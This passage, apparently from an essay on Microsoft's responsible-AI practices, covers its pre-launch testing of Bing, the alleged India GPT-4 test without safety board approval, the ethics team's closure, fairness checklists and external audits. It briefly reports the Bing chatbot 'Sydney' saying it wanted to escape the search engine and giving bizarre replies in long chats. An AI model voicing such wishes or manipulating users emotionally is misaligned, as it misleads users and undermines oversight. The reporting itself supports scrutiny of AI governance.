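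SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Crampton, the head of the Office of Responsible AI, tied the decision to the idea that an AI system must be an appropriate solution to the problem it is meant to solve. In a passage that Canal Meio carried, she wrote that experts had pointed to "the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of 'emotions'". They also doubted that inferences about emotions held up across regions and groups of people, and worried about privacy. More accurate software would not have answered the first objection, because scientists did not agree on what it should measure.

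Microsoft kept face recognition but said new customers would have to apply before using it and existing customers would have a year to get their uses approved. It also limited who could use a service for making synthetic voices and defined the acceptable uses, according to Biometric Update.

Microsoft's review was not the only reason for the withdrawal. Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* that activists and academics had argued for years that companies should not sell such tools. Microsoft acknowledged some of their criticisms. Amazon and Meta had also cut back their use of face recognition. Microsoft may have used the new Standard to act on outside pressure.

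Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the withdrawal was also narrower than it sounded, since it applied only to the Azure Face services. For other systems that infer emotions, Microsoft said only that it needed to analyse them carefully. It kept emotion recognition in Seeing AI, its app for blind people and people with low vision. There is a good case for that exception, because the technology poses less danger to a blind user who wants to know whether a friend is smiling than to a job applicant whose face an employer is scoring. But the scientific objection to emotion recognition applies equally to both uses.

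### Testing before the new Bing

In *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, an undated Microsoft interview, Crampton described the work that preceded the Bing chatbot. She said Microsoft received a new model from OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and immediately assembled a group to test how it behaved without added safeguards. She did not name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4, which powered the new Bing.

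The testers' findings helped Microsoft choose safeguards for combining the model with web search and helped OpenAI improve the model. Microsoft then built tests for particular harms. Crampton gives the example of hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. By November the company had worked out how to measure hallucination and begin to reduce it. The main safeguard was to base Bing's answers on highly ranked search results and link to the sources.

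This is good evidence that Microsoft did substantial work before release and that the work shaped the product. But it is Microsoft's own account, and Crampton does not say what result would have delayed the launch.

### What went wrong with the chatbot

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited set of users in February 2023. In a conversation with New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that the newspaper put the exchange on its front page and that Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public.

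Bing Chat tended to go wrong in long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. The company could have set such a limit before launch if it had understood the problem.

Crampton's account suggests one reason it had not. She said the team considered the model's possible harms "in a web search context". Microsoft seems to have tested Bing mainly as a search engine, but some of its first users talked to it as they would to a person. Linking answers to search results helps with questions about opening hours or historical dates, but it does little for a long personal conversation.

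OpenAI warned Microsoft before the launch that the chatbot might give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. If so, Microsoft knew of the risk and released the chatbot anyway, so the failure was partly one of judgement. The summary does not show whether the warning reached the people who reviewed the product.

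Crampton defended the gradual release by saying that Microsoft knew new problems would emerge, so it invited a small group first, learned from them and added safeguards. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, put it more bluntly: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quoted Mehdi in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* and disagreed. It favoured keeping products in the lab until developers had fully tested them and made them safe.

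No test team could try everything that users would type, and a small preview exposes fewer people to whatever the team missed. But this argument is weaker for problems that testers could reasonably have found beforehand, and holding a long conversation with a chatbot is an obvious thing to try.

### The test in India

A more serious allegation is that Microsoft skipped a review. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get approval from the two companies' joint "deployment safety board", according to the NZ Herald's version of the article. He said the board then learned that Bing was acting strangely towards users and did nothing to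 stop a wider release.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Later reporting supports Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell OpenAI's board. In April 2026 the New Yorker published a similar account, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. It added that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft then reversed its denial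 and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

The confirmation, as Madhyamam reports it, covers only the use of GPT-4. The claim that Microsoft lacked approval still depends on Kokotajlo, who heard it second-hand, and on the insiders who spoke to Hagey and the New Yorker. Some of these sources may be the same people. Still, three separate reports agree on the central point, and Microsoft's original denial now looks wrong.

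Complaints from Indian users are weaker evidence, because a strange reply from Bing in 2022 could have come from an earlier chatbot. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020.

The case casts doubt on Microsoft's 2023 statement to the UK's AI Safety Summit about the joint board's review of GPT-4. Microsoft said that certain levels of capability triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", but a review in early 2023 would have come too late for the users in India. However, the joint board was separate from Microsoft's internal review, and none of these accounts addresses whether the Bing team also skipped the internal steps.

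### The closure of the Ethics and Society team

On 6 March 2023, about a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft told the last members of its Ethics and Society team that it was closing the team, as Platformer first reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team had helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. It created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might do, and had recently been studying the risks of using OpenAI's technology across Microsoft's products.

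At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained audio of a later meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the change. He said that Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. Microsoft eliminated the team five months later.

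Former members of the closed ethics team complained that product teams would lose the people who helped them apply the rules. One told Platformer that designers would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and say "I don't know how this applies". Another said the closure had exposed the business and "human beings" to risk. Meyer (2023) took a similar view in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*.

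Microsoft replied that it had spent six years adding people to this work, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. That May, Crampton wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that the closure reflected the company's experience of which structures worked best. Seven people had lost their jobs, and most of the original team had moved to other parts of Microsoft. According to Mackie's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'*, nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

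The review requirement stayed in force after the closure because the Office of Responsible AI and its rules remained, but Microsoft lost a central group that helped teams meet it. Specialists inside a product team may know the product better, but they work for managers who have a launch date to meet.

A dispute over Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written prompts, better shows how much influence the team had. In a 2022 memo, the team warned that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". It suggested blocking living artists' names and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work for sale when someone searched for that artist. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries that October.

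Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since the company may have chosen safeguards other than the ones the team proposed. The team could identify a problem and propose a remedy, but someone else made the decision.

### When checklists help

Microsoft's researchers were already familiar with the former employee's complaint about principles that nobody knew how to apply. Madaio, Stark and colleagues asked 48 people working on AI at 12 technology companies what would make a fairness checklist useful (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research, and the fourth had been an intern there. They kept the companies anonymous, so the study is better evidence about the industry than about Microsoft.

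The researchers began with 14 interviews about how people dealt with fairness problems. Meanwhile, two of them drafted a checklist with colleagues, covering a system from the first idea to changes after its launch. In two rounds of workshops, 38 people suggested changes to the draft and marked which items would be easy or difficult. The researchers revised the checklist after each round. In the second round, they also showed participants storyboards of how a company might introduce the checklist and asked them to draw their own.

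Most fairness work depended on individuals who cared enough to raise it. One participant felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set point for raising concerns. Others worried that objecting would hurt their careers. A formal checklist could make raising problems part of the job and protect the time needed to fix them, because busy teams drop unofficial work first.

One participant described a checklist for accessibility, which Shum had compared with ethics review. The checklist made clear what teams had to do, but "for a while teams wouldn't block shipping and now they definitely block shipping". This supports Shum's idea that an ethics review could become as routine as the older audits. It also suggests that teams may go on shipping products that fail a check even after it is added to the list.

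Some participants also feared that teams would complete each checklist item superficially and conclude that their product was fair. One recalled that people had treated security checklists this way and had not been secure. Another said a numerical target would be "easy to game, without making things more fair".

Microsoft's checklist has a precedent in aviation. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots sometimes skipped checklist items or ran them together because they thought other checks covered them. Manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines had seldom adapted them to their own way of working.

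Madaio and colleagues therefore left numerical thresholds out of their checklist and wrote items to start discussion. The published *AI Fairness Checklist* warns, for instance, that looking at each demographic group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several. A team could not deal with that by ticking "yes". The measurable release criteria in Microsoft's 2022 Standard make it easier to see when a product has failed, but a team under pressure may choose a number it knows it can reach.

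Participants thought a checklist would work only if it fitted the way their team already built products and if senior managers made fairness a priority. Some wanted it to count when the company judged a team's performance. Microsoft has done much to meet the first condition by building its review into existing engineering routines. The pressure Montgomery described in 2022 made it harder for senior managers to prioritize fairness.

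The researchers learned what practitioners expected but did not test whether the checklist made any product fairer. They recruited largely through mailing lists, social media and contacts, which probably attracted people already interested in the subject. They planned to try the checklist with working teams.

Later research has looked mainly at how people do this work. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) studied how practitioners assess fairness and what support they need. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues) examined how practitioners adapt the fairness checklist to their circumstances, because a general list can be too vague to use. Whether checklists reduce harm is a separate question, and to answer it well, a company would need to compare products built with and without one.

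### What outside checks can show

Microsoft also has outside auditors examine how it manages AI. ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. To earn a certificate, a company must show an independent auditor that it has such a system and follows it. Microsoft says its certification covers many products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

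The certification is useful because someone outside the company has checked that procedures exist and that staff use them. But an auditor of a management system normally looks at a sample of records and does not repeat the company's safety tests. A team could identify a risk, record its reasons for accepting it, and release a harmful product without breaking the procedure.

The Bing cases illustrate the difference, although both came before the standard existed. An audit might have caught a missing approval for the test in India, if the auditor had happened to examine that project. It would have been much less likely to reveal that Microsoft hadn't tested long conversations enough, because that requires judging the product itself.

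Tests by outside experts come closer to checking a particular release. Microsoft, Google and xAI have backed government-led testing of AI models before deployment, according to UC Today's *The New Standard*. Microsoft says it worked over the past year with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and government institutes in Australia, Singapore and the UK on better ways to evaluate AI. It also started a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities. Microsoft describes these as research partnerships and does not say that any partner can delay or block a release.
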